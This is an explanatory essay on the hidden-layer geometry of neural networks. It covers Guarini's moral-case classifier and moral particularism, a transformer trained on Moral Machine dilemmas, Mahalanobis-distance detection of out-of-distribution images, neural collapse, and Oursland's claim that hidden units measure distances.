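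Guarini therefore turns to the arrangement of the cases. Killing generally moves a case towards the impermissible end of the first component, and freedom from a burden generally moves it the other way. He argues that if the combination were indivisible, nothing would explain this order, or the distance result that places C, the killing he singled out, closer to the permissible cases. An ultra holist cannot say that freedom from a burden moves C towards those cases, because that would give freedom a contribution of its own.

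Guarini also argues that ultra holism makes learning impossible. If the parts of a case do not matter, two cases cannot share anything morally relevant, so every case must be equally far from every other in similarity space, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. A new case would then resemble all the old ones equally, and a learner would have no basis for classifying it. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises a similar doubt about whether Dancy's own particularism can explain why some cases are more alike than others.

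The order along the first component counts against ultra holism, but unequal distances alone do not. At most 25 points can be equally far from one another in 24 dimensions, so 326 distinct cases would be unevenly spaced whatever the network had learned. It matters more that the spacing follows shared features, but this could come partly from the input. Cases that share phrases give the network similar numbers, and even an untrained network with random weights would probably place many of them close together. An ultra holist could also accept that the hidden layer groups cases by their descriptions and still deny that the parts contribute separately to the verdict. Running the same cases through an untrained network would show how much of the arrangement comes from learning the verdicts.

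### Average shifts and single cases

Guarini's evidence about the first component concerns what features do "in general". A feature can move cases one way on average and still do something else in a particular kind of case. Suppose that positive positions on the first component are impermissible, that allowing someone to die lies at −1, that allowing someone to die with freedom from a burden lies at −4, and that killing alone lies at 5. A killing that brings freedom could then lie in several places:

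| Effect of killing on freedom's contribution | Position of killing with freedom | Shift from freedom in killings | Average shift from freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Weakens it | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Removes it | 5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Reverses it | 6 | +1 | −1 |

The average gives the two verbs equal weight because freedom results from 37 killings and 37 cases of allowing to die in Guarini's set. In every row, freedom moves cases towards permissibility on average, and the verdicts are the same. Yet a strong contributory standard for freedom fits only the first row, and a weak one fits only the first two. A holist would expect the last two rows. Someone might also hold the view that the reversal represents, since wanting to be rid of a burden may help to excuse letting a person die, while killing for one's own benefit may seem worse than killing without that motive.

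Guarini's test with an unknown verb does not distinguish between the rows either, since it shows at most how freedom counts when neither killing nor allowing to die is present. If the 37 killings and the 37 cases of allowing to die are matched pairs, replacing "allows to die" with "kills" changes the verdict from permissible to impermissible in every pair, so freedom neither removes nor reverses the contribution of killing. It is still unknown whether killing changes the contribution of freedom.

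To see such an interaction in a plot, one can draw an arrow from each case to the same case with freedom added. If freedom contributes a fixed amount, the arrow for killing has the same length and direction as the arrow for allowing to die, and the four cases form a parallelogram. In the full activation space, the interaction is the difference between the arrows:

(h_killing+freedom − h_killing) − (h_allowing+freedom − h_allowing)

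where each h is an activation vector. As with single features, multiplying by the output weights gives its effect on the score, which may be zero however large the interaction looks in the plot.

The features almost certainly interact, because the hidden units are non-linear, so the strong contributory standard is unlikely to hold exactly. The weak standard may hold, but confirming it would require checking the direction of the arrow in each pair. Guarini acknowledges that he has not yet analysed whether some features strengthen or weaken the contributions of others.

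### Dancy's moderate holism

Dancy is a moderate holist, who thinks a feature can have a default direction but other features can cancel or reverse it. He rejects both ultra holism and what he calls extreme holism, on which features contribute separately but have no usual direction.

Guarini argues that extreme holism cannot explain how anyone classifies new cases, because a learner who knows nothing about how a feature usually counts has nothing to carry over from old cases. The networks that Shultz and colleagues trained on continuous XOR are a possible counterexample. In that task a high x counts towards "yes" about as often as towards "no", depending on y, yet the rule covers every new pair of inputs, so a learner can carry over a pattern of combinations. This doesn't help particularists much, though, because the pattern is itself a short and exact rule. As *Moral Particularism and Moral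 Generalism* explains, reasons may vary with context in ways that principles can still capture.

Moderate holism is harder to refute, partly because it is a claim about what is possible. Dancy would insist only that features could change direction, even if some never do in practice. A network with 18 phrases in which killing always counts against an act is therefore not a counterexample. Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that enable them. Having promised to do something is a reason to do it. The absence of duress is not a further reason, but a promise made under duress might not be a reason. A generalist can keep adding such conditions to a principle. In Dancy's view, the longer principle then guarantees that the case contains a reason, but the reason is still just the promise.

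He also has an account of learning, in which experience teaches a person the range of differences that a feature can make, much as a competent speaker knows that "and" works one way in "two and two make four" and another way when it joins two statements. Past cases suggest what to look for in a new one but don't determine what the person will find. This account fits a recurrent network rather well, since the effect of each phrase depends on what the context units already hold.

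Guarini's reply challenges Dancy's test for recognising a default. Dancy holds that a feature needs explaining when it departs from its default but not when it follows it. Guarini describes people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. To get out, they have to kill him in the first case, wound him gravely in the second, and only ask him to make an effort in the third. The first case is morally much more like the second than the third. Guarini's explanation is that killing and wounding still count against the rescue, even if the lives saved outweigh them. If saving lives cancelled the contribution of killing, the first case should look as harmless as the third. But when he tells colleagues that the killing still counts, they often press him to explain why, so a feature can need explaining even when it follows its default.

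The cave cases are good evidence that killing keeps its direction, but Guarini accepts that moderate holism allows this. They are weaker evidence against Dancy's test, because the colleagues ask why they should believe that the killing still counts, while Dancy's claim is about what makes it count. Guarini's answer does not mention any further feature of the cave that makes the killing count.

They also disagree about how to find a feature's direction. The traditional method is to imagine that the feature is the only relevant one. Dancy compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution by imagining the match with no other players on the field. Guarini's modified test removes the other contributing features but keeps the enabling conditions. He notes that this works only if no contributing feature also enables or disables another. In the last two rows of the table, killing does this to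 freedom, so using the test assumes part of what is in dispute.

Guarini allows the badness of killing to vary a good deal. Planning may make a killing in a bank robbery worse, but careful planning in a defensive war may make killing less bad by keeping it within limits. A weak contributory standard can hold even if endlessly many such conditions affect how much a feature counts. It needs only a "surveyable" list, one short enough to use in reasoning, of the conditions that affect whether the feature counts for or against an act. Computers can work with much longer rules than people can. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* mentions an operating system whose 200 million lines of code would fill about 1,000 volumes.

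Guarini therefore suggests a position between the two camps. A system might master moral cases only if features had strong tendencies to count in certain directions, even though nobody could list all the exceptions in ordinary language. He does not claim that his network is such a system. Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss another middle view, weak particularism, on which some features vary in direction and others do not. The Moral Case Classifier could fit this view, with killing always counting in the same direction and freedom varying.

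The directions depend on the verdicts that Guarini chose for training. If he had labelled cases on the view that freedom makes killing worse, a successful network would have had to learn the reversal. The network's hidden layer can show what kinds of regularity are enough to produce the verdicts he chose, but people's reasons might still work differently. Guarini takes no firm position on the structure of human moral reasons.

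### Can distance capture moral similarity?

Guarini considers the objection, which he takes from Laakso and Cottrell, that the choice of Mahalanobis distance is arbitrary. He replies that contributory standards are compatible with many measures. A different measure might change which cases count as similar, but critics would still have to explain similarity without separate contributions. This reply defends the general idea of contributory standards, but not his more specific claim that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden layer, because that claim rests on C's Mahalanobis distances.

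The psychologists Markman and Gentner object that a single distance does not show in what respects two things are alike. Guarini answers that the components do. Freedom from a burden shows up on the fifth component, while self-defence and the suffering of many innocents show up on others. But several features can share a component, as they do on the fifth, so a high score on a component does not identify which feature produced it.

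Gentner's theory of analogy also stresses relations between the parts of a case. "Ann hit Bob because Bob attacked her" and "Ann hit Bob because she had attacked him" involve the same people and kinds of act, but the relations differ, and so does the moral judgement. The Moral Case Classifier does not have to infer these relations, because its input includes self-defence as a ready-made phrase. Guarini concedes that his cases contain no relations between relations. He thinks that a similar network could learn them, perhaps as subspaces within subspaces, but he has not tested this.

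Similarity in argument also has a direction. Calling a butcher a surgeon is a compliment, while calling a surgeon a butcher is an insult. Arguing from the violinist to abortion likewise differs from arguing the other way. Guarini suggests that the context can supply the direction, because people argue from cases they agree on to cases they dispute. For someone reasoning alone, he proposes using a mismatch between verdict and distance. If a person judges abortion after rape impermissible but places it closer to a group of permissible cases that includes the violinist, they might argue from the violinist to abortion. This proposal depends on measuring similarity well, and C's distances are open to several other explanations. The mismatch also does not determine which verdict to give up, so the person could instead decide that disconnecting the violinist is wrong.

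Another problem is that the network can use only the features in its input. Rape and enslavement both violate a person's autonomy, but the words "rapes" and "enslaves" alone don't give the network that shared feature. Guarini proposes a second system that infers such features and adds them to the description. The classifier would then need more training to use them, whereas people can suddenly see old cases differently after learning a concept. He suggests that a few new training cases might be enough, but calls the proposal sketchy and too simple.

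### When the order of information matters

A recurrent network's verdict can also change when the same features arrive in a different order. Neither side of the philosophical debate would welcome this. Dancy allows that context can change a reason, but the order in which someone hears the facts is not normally morally relevant.

*Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* treats some order effects as local failures of intelligence and examines whether the mechanism behind them has benefits. Of Guarini and Benko's two networks, the one with order effects was better at learning and at tolerating noise. This suggests that order effects may be a drawback of a useful way of processing cases, although comparing two networks cannot show that every network must have this drawback.

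Order also affects people's moral judgements. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025) reports order effects even for dilemmas with little emotional force and for judgements about whether an act breaks a rule. When the dilemmas involved sacrificing objects instead of people, the effect disappeared or became symmetrical.

### A small transformer for moral dilemmas

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) uses other methods to explain a network trained on far more data. The data come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions about dilemmas for self-driving cars. The network predicts which of two outcomes a person preferred. Its input has one token for each of 23 character types in each outcome. Each token's vector encodes the character type, the number of those characters and the outcome they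 belong to.

The network is a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters. In each layer, a step called attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from the others, and a block of hidden units then processes each token separately. An extra token collects the information for the final choice. The network correctly predicted 77.1% of choices in scenarios kept out of training, and versions of other sizes scored between 76.5% and 77.5%. Since people can disagree about the same dilemma, no model could be expected to reach 100%.

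This network had its own order effect, since swapping the two outcomes could change its answer. Goel and colleagues removed the effect by running each dilemma in both orders and averaging the results.

They generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and used regression to estimate how each character's presence changes the probability of choosing an outcome, with group sizes held fixed. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 0.12 on average and a girl by 0.09, while a criminal lowered it by 0.10 and a homeless person by 0.04. These figures measure influence on the output, which a position on a principal component does not. But as averages, they have the same weakness as the average shift from freedom. A criminal might count heavily against a group of adults and hardly at all against a group with children. Comparing four versions of each dilemma, with and without the criminal and with and without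 a child, would show whether this happens.

Another of their calculations, made for a different purpose, comes closer to testing contributory standards. They derived a weight for each character from the network's choices between pairs, setting the weight of a man to 1. They then scored each outcome by adding up the weights of all the characters in it. This is a strong contributory standard, since each character always counts for the same amount. The network's choices matched the scores in 92.1% of 350,000 test scenarios, compared with 77.7% for always giving the more common answer. Fixed contributions close about 65% of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement. The remaining mismatches could come from interactions, from inaccurate weights, or from contributions that don't grow in proportion to the number of characters, if three men count for less than three times one man.

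Goel and colleagues wanted the scores to find hidden units that compute them. Their method, circuit probing, searches for a small set of units whose activations are similar for scenarios with the same answer and different for scenarios with different answers. It selected 45 of the 256 hidden units in the second layer. Measured on these units alone, a scenario's nearest neighbour had the same answer about 95% of the time. A map of their activations would therefore separate the answers well, but the network relies on them only a little. When Goel and colleagues switched them off, agreement with the scores fell from 92.1% to 90.8%, a loss of about 8% of the network's margin over the baseline. Switching off 45 random units had almost no effect, so the selected units do contribute, but most of the information must reach the output by other routes.

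Goel and colleagues also looked for the layer in which each bias arises. For every attention head, a part of a layer with its own attention weights, they multiplied the variance of the weights by the strength of their correlation with the bias. Bias against criminals was concentrated in the first layer, and bias in favour of humans over animals mainly in the second. They therefore propose reducing the bias against criminals by fixing the attention weights of one first-layer head, but they have not tried it. The measure is only correlational, and attention weights that vary a lot may have little effect on the choice.

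Combining attention weights with gradients gave an estimate of each token's relevance in a single dilemma. In a choice between three men and three criminals, the criminal token had by far the highest relevance, 0.27. The tokens for male and female doctors each scored 0.03, more than the 0.01 for the men, although the dilemma contained no doctors. Every character type has a token even when its number is zero, so the network may be responding to the absence of doctors, or the scores may be noise. Changing the number of doctors would show whether the network is sensitive to them, but removing their tokens would be a better test of whether their absence matters.

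## Image classifiers: why low-variance components drive Mahalanobis distance

Guarini used Mahalanobis distance to determine which of two groups a case resembles. Researchers working on image classifiers mostly use it to find images that resemble none of the groups. A network trained on ten kinds of object will assign even a picture of a house number to one of those ten classes, often with high confidence. A detector can flag such out-of-distribution images if their activation vectors lie far from those of the training images. Because these networks have hundreds of hidden units and are tested on tens of thousands of images, researchers can also measure which components make a distance large.

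### From a softmax readout to a distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the detector that most later work builds on. It starts from the readout. With more than two classes, the readout computes a score for each class c, s_c = w_cᵀh + b_c, where h is the activation vector of the penultimate layer. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

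P(c | h) = exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

As mentioned earlier, Gaussian clusters with a pooled covariance matrix S lead to the same formula. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that class c has mean m_c. Its density at h is proportional to exp(−D_c²/2), where D_c is the Mahalanobis distance from h to m_c. Multiplying out the square gives

−D_c²/2 = −hᵀS⁻¹h/2 + m_cᵀS⁻¹h − m_cᵀS⁻¹m_c/2

The first term cancels, as it did with two clusters, leaving a softmax readout with weights S⁻¹m_c and constants −m_cᵀS⁻¹m_c/2. Lee and colleagues concluded that the activations of a trained softmax network "might also follow" Gaussian distributions of this kind.

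"Might" is the right word because the argument runs in only one direction. If we multiply every class's density by the same function of h, the class probabilities keep their softmax form and their weights, and only the constants can change. A softmax readout therefore carries no information about that common factor, which reflects how often activation vectors like h occur and which a detector of unfamiliar images needs.

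Lee and colleagues computed the class means and the pooled covariance matrix from the training images, measured each new image's distance to the nearest class mean, and flagged the image if the distance exceeded a threshold. They also checked that assigning images to the nearest mean classifies them about as accurately as the softmax readout. That supports their model in the directions that separate the classes, but doesn't test it in other directions.

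### Measuring detection

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At each distance threshold, the detector accepts some share of the familiar images and, by mistake, some share of the unfamiliar ones. The curve plots the first share against the second for all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image has a smaller distance than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar images have distances of 1, 2 and 4, and three unfamiliar ones have distances of 3, 5 and 6, the familiar image has the smaller distance in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

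Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Their unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Using the network's highest softmax probability as the score gave an AUROC of 89.88%, and using plain Mahalanobis distance in the penultimate layer gave 93.92%. ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts the softmax and the input image, gave 96.65%.

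Lee and colleagues then added two techniques that raised the distance's AUROC to 99.14%, above ODIN's. The first shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then measures the distance again. The second combines distances from several layers, using weights learned from a validation set that included 1,000 of the unfamiliar images. A detector in use would rarely have such examples. When they instead tuned the method on adversarial images (familiar images altered to mislead the network), its AUROC was 95.5%, against 86.5% for ODIN tuned the same way.

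### Which components do the detecting

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted the explanation because real classes do not share a covariance matrix. They used the identity that splits a squared Mahalanobis distance into one term per principal component, and defined a partial distance that adds up only the terms in a chosen set A:

D_A² = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ, for the components i in A

They applied it to the 512 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, again with SVHN as the unfamiliar images. The first nine components explained almost all the variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained new linear classifiers, by logistic regression, on different sets of components:

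| Components | Detection (AUROC, %) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 | 94.11 |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09 | 94.05 |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05 | 20.48 |

The first nine components are enough to classify images, but they detect unfamiliar images only about as well as Euclidean distance (89.33%), which is worse than the full Mahalanobis distance. The other 503 components detect unfamiliar images as well as the full distance does, even though they are nearly useless for classification, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

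The two columns use slightly different components. Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted each image's class mean before finding the components for detection, but not for classification. They also measured distance with the classification components, and numbers 10 to 512 again gave an AUROC of 93.94%, so the contrast does not depend on this difference. The 20.48% may be somewhat too low because logistic regression usually penalises large weights, which reduces the influence of inputs that barely vary unless one rescales them first.

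The number nine comes from the network having ten classes. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and the differences between ten weight vectors span at most nine dimensions. An activation vector in a 512-unit layer can therefore move in at least 503 dimensions without changing any class probability. Principal components need not line up with these dimensions, but the classification results suggest that they nearly do in this network.

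In the Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, every component counts equally. Each one adds 1 on average to a training image's squared distance from its own class mean, so components 10 to 512 account for 503 of the average total of 512. An unfamiliar image can therefore have a large distance even if its scores on the first nine components are ordinary. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the house-number images varied more than the CIFAR-10 test images even along components 370 to 420, where the training images hardly vary.

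Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a detector worked about as well without class information. They fitted a single Gaussian to all the training images, ignoring their labels, and measured distance from the overall mean. The AUROC was 93.92%, the same as with class means. When they added Lee and colleagues' two additional techniques, it was 99.10%, compared with 99.14% with class means. This is unsurprising because ignoring the labels adds the variance between classes to the covariance matrix, but ten class means span at most nine dimensions, so little else changes.

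Class labels help in some cases. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the version with class means detected one type of adversarial image with an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 73.5% for the label-free version.

The advantage depends on the network. A digit classifier with only two units in its penultimate layer had no low-variance directions left over, and Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than Euclidean distance (80.78% against 82.88%). Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested networks trained by metric learning, which teaches a network to place similar images close together instead of training a softmax readout. On handwritten characters, Euclidean distance did better in two of these networks (84.71% against 80.34%, and 72.43% against 57.47%).

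### An unusual image and its class

The nearest mean can still give the right class, as Lee and colleagues found, even though 503 components dominate the distance and contain almost no class information. With a pooled covariance, any component along which the class means coincide adds the same amount to the distance from every class, so it does not affect which mean is nearest.

Suppose two classes have means (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with pooled variances of 1 and 0.01 along the two axes, and the readout uses only the first axis. One image has the activation vector (2, 0) and another has (2, 0.5).

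| Image | Squared distance to class 1 | Squared distance to class 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| (2, 0.5) | 41 | 25 | 16 |

The readout gives both images the same class probabilities, and both are nearer to class 2 by the same margin. But the second image is five standard deviations from the nearest mean, and a detector would probably flag it. The difference between an image's distances to the class means indicates its class, but both distances can be large entirely because of an axis that has no effect on the classification.

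A large Mahalanobis distance can show that an input is unusual without explaining why the network chose its class. Explaining that choice requires comparing the distances to different classes, component by component, and checking that the readout uses the components responsible for the differences. Components on which the class means agree cancel out of this comparison only if the distances use a pooled covariance. If each class has its own covariance, a direction that the readout ignores can change which class is nearest.

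A network may also classify an unusual image correctly. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that scores based on hidden activations were better than confidence scores at identifying unusual medical images but worse at predicting which images the network would misclassify. Rejecting images by their activation-based scores can therefore discard correct classifications. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that an image from a new source can still produce typical activations. It also argues that only a few dimensions help detect unfamiliar inputs, and that a network usually cannot identify those dimensions without examples of such inputs.

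Mahalanobis distance can still help predict errors. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) found that across their tasks, predictions got worse as the distance increased. Their method uses the distance to decide how much of a network's prediction to replace with a fallback that the user chooses in advance. They point out that the fallback is necessary because the distance does not determine what the network should have predicted.

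### Neural collapse

The concentration of class information in nine components is part of a wider pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks classified almost all the training images correctly. They found four trends in the penultimate layer and the readout, which they named neural collapse:

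1. The activation vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean, so the variance within classes approaches zero.
2. The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and spread as far apart as possible. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron.
3. The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean, measured from the overall mean.
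4. The readout comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest by Euclidean distance.

With C classes, the class means then span C − 1 dimensions. If collapse were complete, the activations would vary only in those dimensions, and their principal components would describe only the class means.

Complete collapse would also make Mahalanobis distance undefined, because a covariance matrix of zeros has no inverse. Partial collapse doesn't necessarily change how images rank by distance. If every within-class variance shrank by the same factor and the offsets of new images stayed the same, all squared distances would grow by that factor and the ranking would stay the same. Problems arise when training images collapse more than new ones, or when the variances become so small that the calculation needs a correction.

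Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, new images of the same classes did not collapse in this way. A covariance matrix estimated from training images therefore understates how much new images of those classes vary. If the standard deviation along some component is 0.1 for training images but 0.3 for new ones, that component adds 9 on average to the new images' squared distance instead of 1, and they begin to look unfamiliar even though they belong to the same classes.

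The usual correction for tiny variances is to add a small constant r to each variance, so that component i contributes yᵢ²/(λᵢ + r) to the squared distance. This keeps the inverse stable but can remove the signal. For example, an offset of 0.05 along a component with variance 0.0001 adds 25 to the squared distance without the correction, but only about 0.25 with r = 0.01.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that this causes detectors to fail when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. The features that mark an image as a satellite photograph are the same in every class, so the network does not need to preserve them to tell the classes apart. They tested ResNet-50 networks with 2,048 penultimate units on eight such datasets and measured the effective rank of the activations, which is 10 if the variance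 is spread evenly over ten components and lower if it is uneven. In six datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. In the other two, images within a class varied much more, and the effective rank was about 62 times the number of classes for photographs of rocks and 13 times for photographs of rubbish.

Some of the signal remained. In 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed datasets, unfamiliar images had larger activations than familiar ones outside the main class directions. But these activations were small for both kinds of image, and the corrected Mahalanobis distance could make little use of the difference. Yang and colleagues do not claim that every possible score would fail.

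The proposed remedy is to train the network to also reproduce some of the activations of DINOv2, a larger network trained without labels on varied images, after removing the directions that separate the classes. This increased the effective rank in 39 of 40 tests and improved detection of images from other domains. For Mahalanobis distance, the false-positive rate (the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones) fell by 11.61 percentage points on average.

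With DINOv2's activations, the false-positive rate was 1.09% when detecting images from other domains, but 81.21% when detecting new classes from the same domain. Directions that reveal a change of domain may therefore help little in detecting an unfamiliar class of familiar-looking images. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* and *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) both report that Mahalanobis distance often performs poorly on such images. The second paper improves the results for a ResNet-18 by adjusting the covariance matrix.

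### Whether tighter clusters help

Evidence on the effect of collapse is mixed. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a training penalty that pulls each image's activation vector towards its class mean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose, but the average AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar image fell from 94.83% to 93.66%. The drop is small, and the score came from a small network that combined Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. That network had also trained on 5,000 images of house numbers, one of the three unfamiliar kinds, although Ray tested it on different house-number images.

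*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of the same network. The more collapsed layer had a lower average detection error over eight datasets, 69.49% against 90.59%, but a higher error when reused for new classification tasks, 84.37% against 57.42%. The layers also differ in depth and function, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tighter clusters either.

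A tight cluster can help because it leaves familiar images close to one class mean and far from the others. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, sorted each image's Mahalanobis distances to all the class means and found that the smallest distance stood out more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. They therefore added the variance of an image's squared distances across classes to the usual score. This improved on earlier Mahalanobis detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

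Their result qualifies Kamoi and Kobayashi's. With a pooled covariance, anything that adds equally to all the distances leaves their variance unchanged, so the new term depends only on directions that distinguish the classes. Those directions must then contain some information about unfamiliarity that the distance to the nearest mean misses. But geometry limits the improvement. One thousand class means need 999 dimensions to be equally far apart, and a common vision transformer has only 768 units in its penultimate layer. Kim and Yoon found a weaker contrast in that model.

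### The length of the activation vector

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein traced many failures to the length of the activation vector (its Euclidean distance from the origin). In the SwinV2 transformer, lengths varied far more between and within classes than Gaussian clusters with a pooled covariance would allow. Images with short activation vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar. When they lengthened the vectors of unfamiliar images, detection improved, and when they shortened them, it got worse.

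This explains why the detector can fail on images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Plain black or single-colour images, for example, often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. The detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images when using SwinV2, and 14 when using another transformer.

The fix is to divide every activation vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. Both networks then passed all 17 tests. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the average false-positive rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three networks did not improve. Two of those three were transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, and their vector lengths already varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts.

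Dividing an activation vector by its length also removes information that the readout uses. If the readout has no constant terms, scaling the vector multiplies all its class scores by the same number. The chosen class stays the same, but the probabilities change because the softmax is more confident for longer vectors. Leaving out length makes Mahalanobis distance better at detecting unfamiliar images.

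Janiak and colleagues make the amount of normalisation adjustable by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives it length 1. The best β varied widely between networks and sets of unfamiliar images, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They choose β using the local dimension of the familiar images (roughly how many directions are available for moving between neighbouring points) and how steeply the variances within classes fall from one component to the next. Across twelve transformers, the average false-positive rate was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β.

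Networks with a lower product of the same two properties also tended to be better at detection. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of detection performance, and networks that differed by more than ten percentage points in accuracy often performed equally well at detection.

Janiak and colleagues also tested these larger networks by computing the distance from only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance components. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet got its best results mainly from the low-variance components, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet had. Some other networks came close to their best results with a few high-variance components, while others needed nearly all the components. Using components along which unfamiliar images differed greatly on average did not always lower the false-positive rate, because the distances of familiar images can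 also vary widely.

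## Digit classifiers: do single units measure distance?

Detectors of unfamiliar images compute Mahalanobis distances outside the network, from activations that the network uses for something else. Alan Oursland proposes that a network's own units compute such distances. If he is right, a hidden unit's activation has a definite statistical meaning, and the distance is something the network computes as well as a measure that a researcher can choose to apply, as Guarini did to the moral cases.

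### One unit as one term of the distance

A squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term, y²/λ, for each principal component. Take a single component v of a cluster with mean m. The square root of its term is

|vᵀ(x − m)| / √λ = |wᵀx + b|, with w = v/√λ and b = −vᵀm/√λ

Oursland points out that the right-hand side is a linear unit followed by an absolute value. Two rectified linear units (ReLUs) with opposite weights and constants can compute the same value. If the linear unit's output is z, one ReLU outputs z when z is positive, the other outputs −z when z is negative, and their sum is |z|.

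The four points used earlier to introduce principal components have a mean of (3, 3) and a variance of 4 along the first component, (1, 1)/√2. A unit that measures distance along this component, in standard deviations, has two weights of 0.354 and a constant of −2.12. Its total is 1.41 for the input (5, 5) and −1.41 for (1, 1), so its output, the absolute value, is 1.41 for both, which is their Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The input (4, 2) gets 0 because it differs from the mean only along the second component. A second unit, with weights 0.707 and −0.707 and no constant, measures that difference. To obtain the full distance, the network would have to square the two outputs, add them and take the square root, but an ordinary readout only takes a weighted sum.

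Researchers usually treat a large activation as strong evidence that a feature is present, a reading Oursland calls intensity. If the output instead measures distance, a small value means a close match. The first unit's output of 0 for (4, 2) then means that the input is exactly at the cluster's mean in that direction, rather than that the feature is absent. A single ReLU outputs 0 for every input on the inactive side of its boundary, so all of those inputs count as perfect matches.

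### What the algebra leaves open

For any weights, including the random ones before training, the absolute value of a unit's total, |wᵀx + b|, is proportional to the distance from x to the flat boundary where the total is zero. It is a Mahalanobis distance along one of a cluster's principal components only if the weights point along that component and the total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the cluster. Training a network to classify digits does not directly require either condition.

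Different weights can also produce the same full distance. In the example, the two units could instead have weights (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75), each with a constant of −1.5. Both would then give 1 for (5, 5), and the distance would again be √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, although neither unit's weights point along a component. In general, the distance depends on the weight matrix W only through WᵀW, which must equal the inverse covariance matrix, and rotating the weights leaves WᵀW unchanged. Oursland accepts this and thinks units are unlikely to learn the components themselves. The claim about single units is then much weaker, since only the layer as a whole would reflect the cluster's shape.

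The intensity and distance readings can also describe the same unit. If a unit's output is large for images of a 3, one can call it evidence for a 3 or a distance from everything that is not a 3. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, says that the computation is the same either way and only its interpretation differs. Testing the distance reading therefore requires a prediction about the weights or behaviour of trained networks that does not also follow from the intensity reading.

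### Shifting, scaling and capping the units

Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, looked for such a difference in networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. He trained 20 networks with absolute-value units and 20 with ReLUs, each with one hidden layer. He then altered the hidden units' totals before the activation function and measured accuracy on the training images. He expected shifting the totals to disrupt distances, because it moves each unit's boundary. He expected multiplying or capping them to disrupt intensities, because it changes mainly the large values.

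| Change to every hidden unit's total | Accuracy, absolute value (%) | Accuracy, ReLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 98.33 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 99.99 | 98.33 |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 99.98 | 98.10 |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | 94.76 | 75.33 |
| Capped at 50% of its maximum | 99.60 | 98.14 |
| Capped at 10% of its maximum | 71.05 | 87.56 |
| Shifted up by 10% of its range | 81.40 | 96.31 |
| Shifted up by 25% of its range | 23.43 | 81.60 |
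| Shifted down by 25% of its range | 49.03 | 90.24 |

The same results would be expected whether or not the hidden units measure distance, so they do not establish Oursland's conclusion that the networks rely on distances. Suppose two active ReLUs output 3 and 2, with weights of 2 and −1 to class A and −1 and 3 to class B. Class A wins by 4 to 3. Doubling both outputs leaves A ahead, 8 to 6, while adding 2 to each puts B ahead, 7 to 6. This holds whatever the outputs mean. Scaling all the hidden outputs together changes only the length of the activation vector, so it can change the winning class only through the readout's constants. The drop at 0.01 would be expected if those constants had begun to outweigh the weighted outputs.

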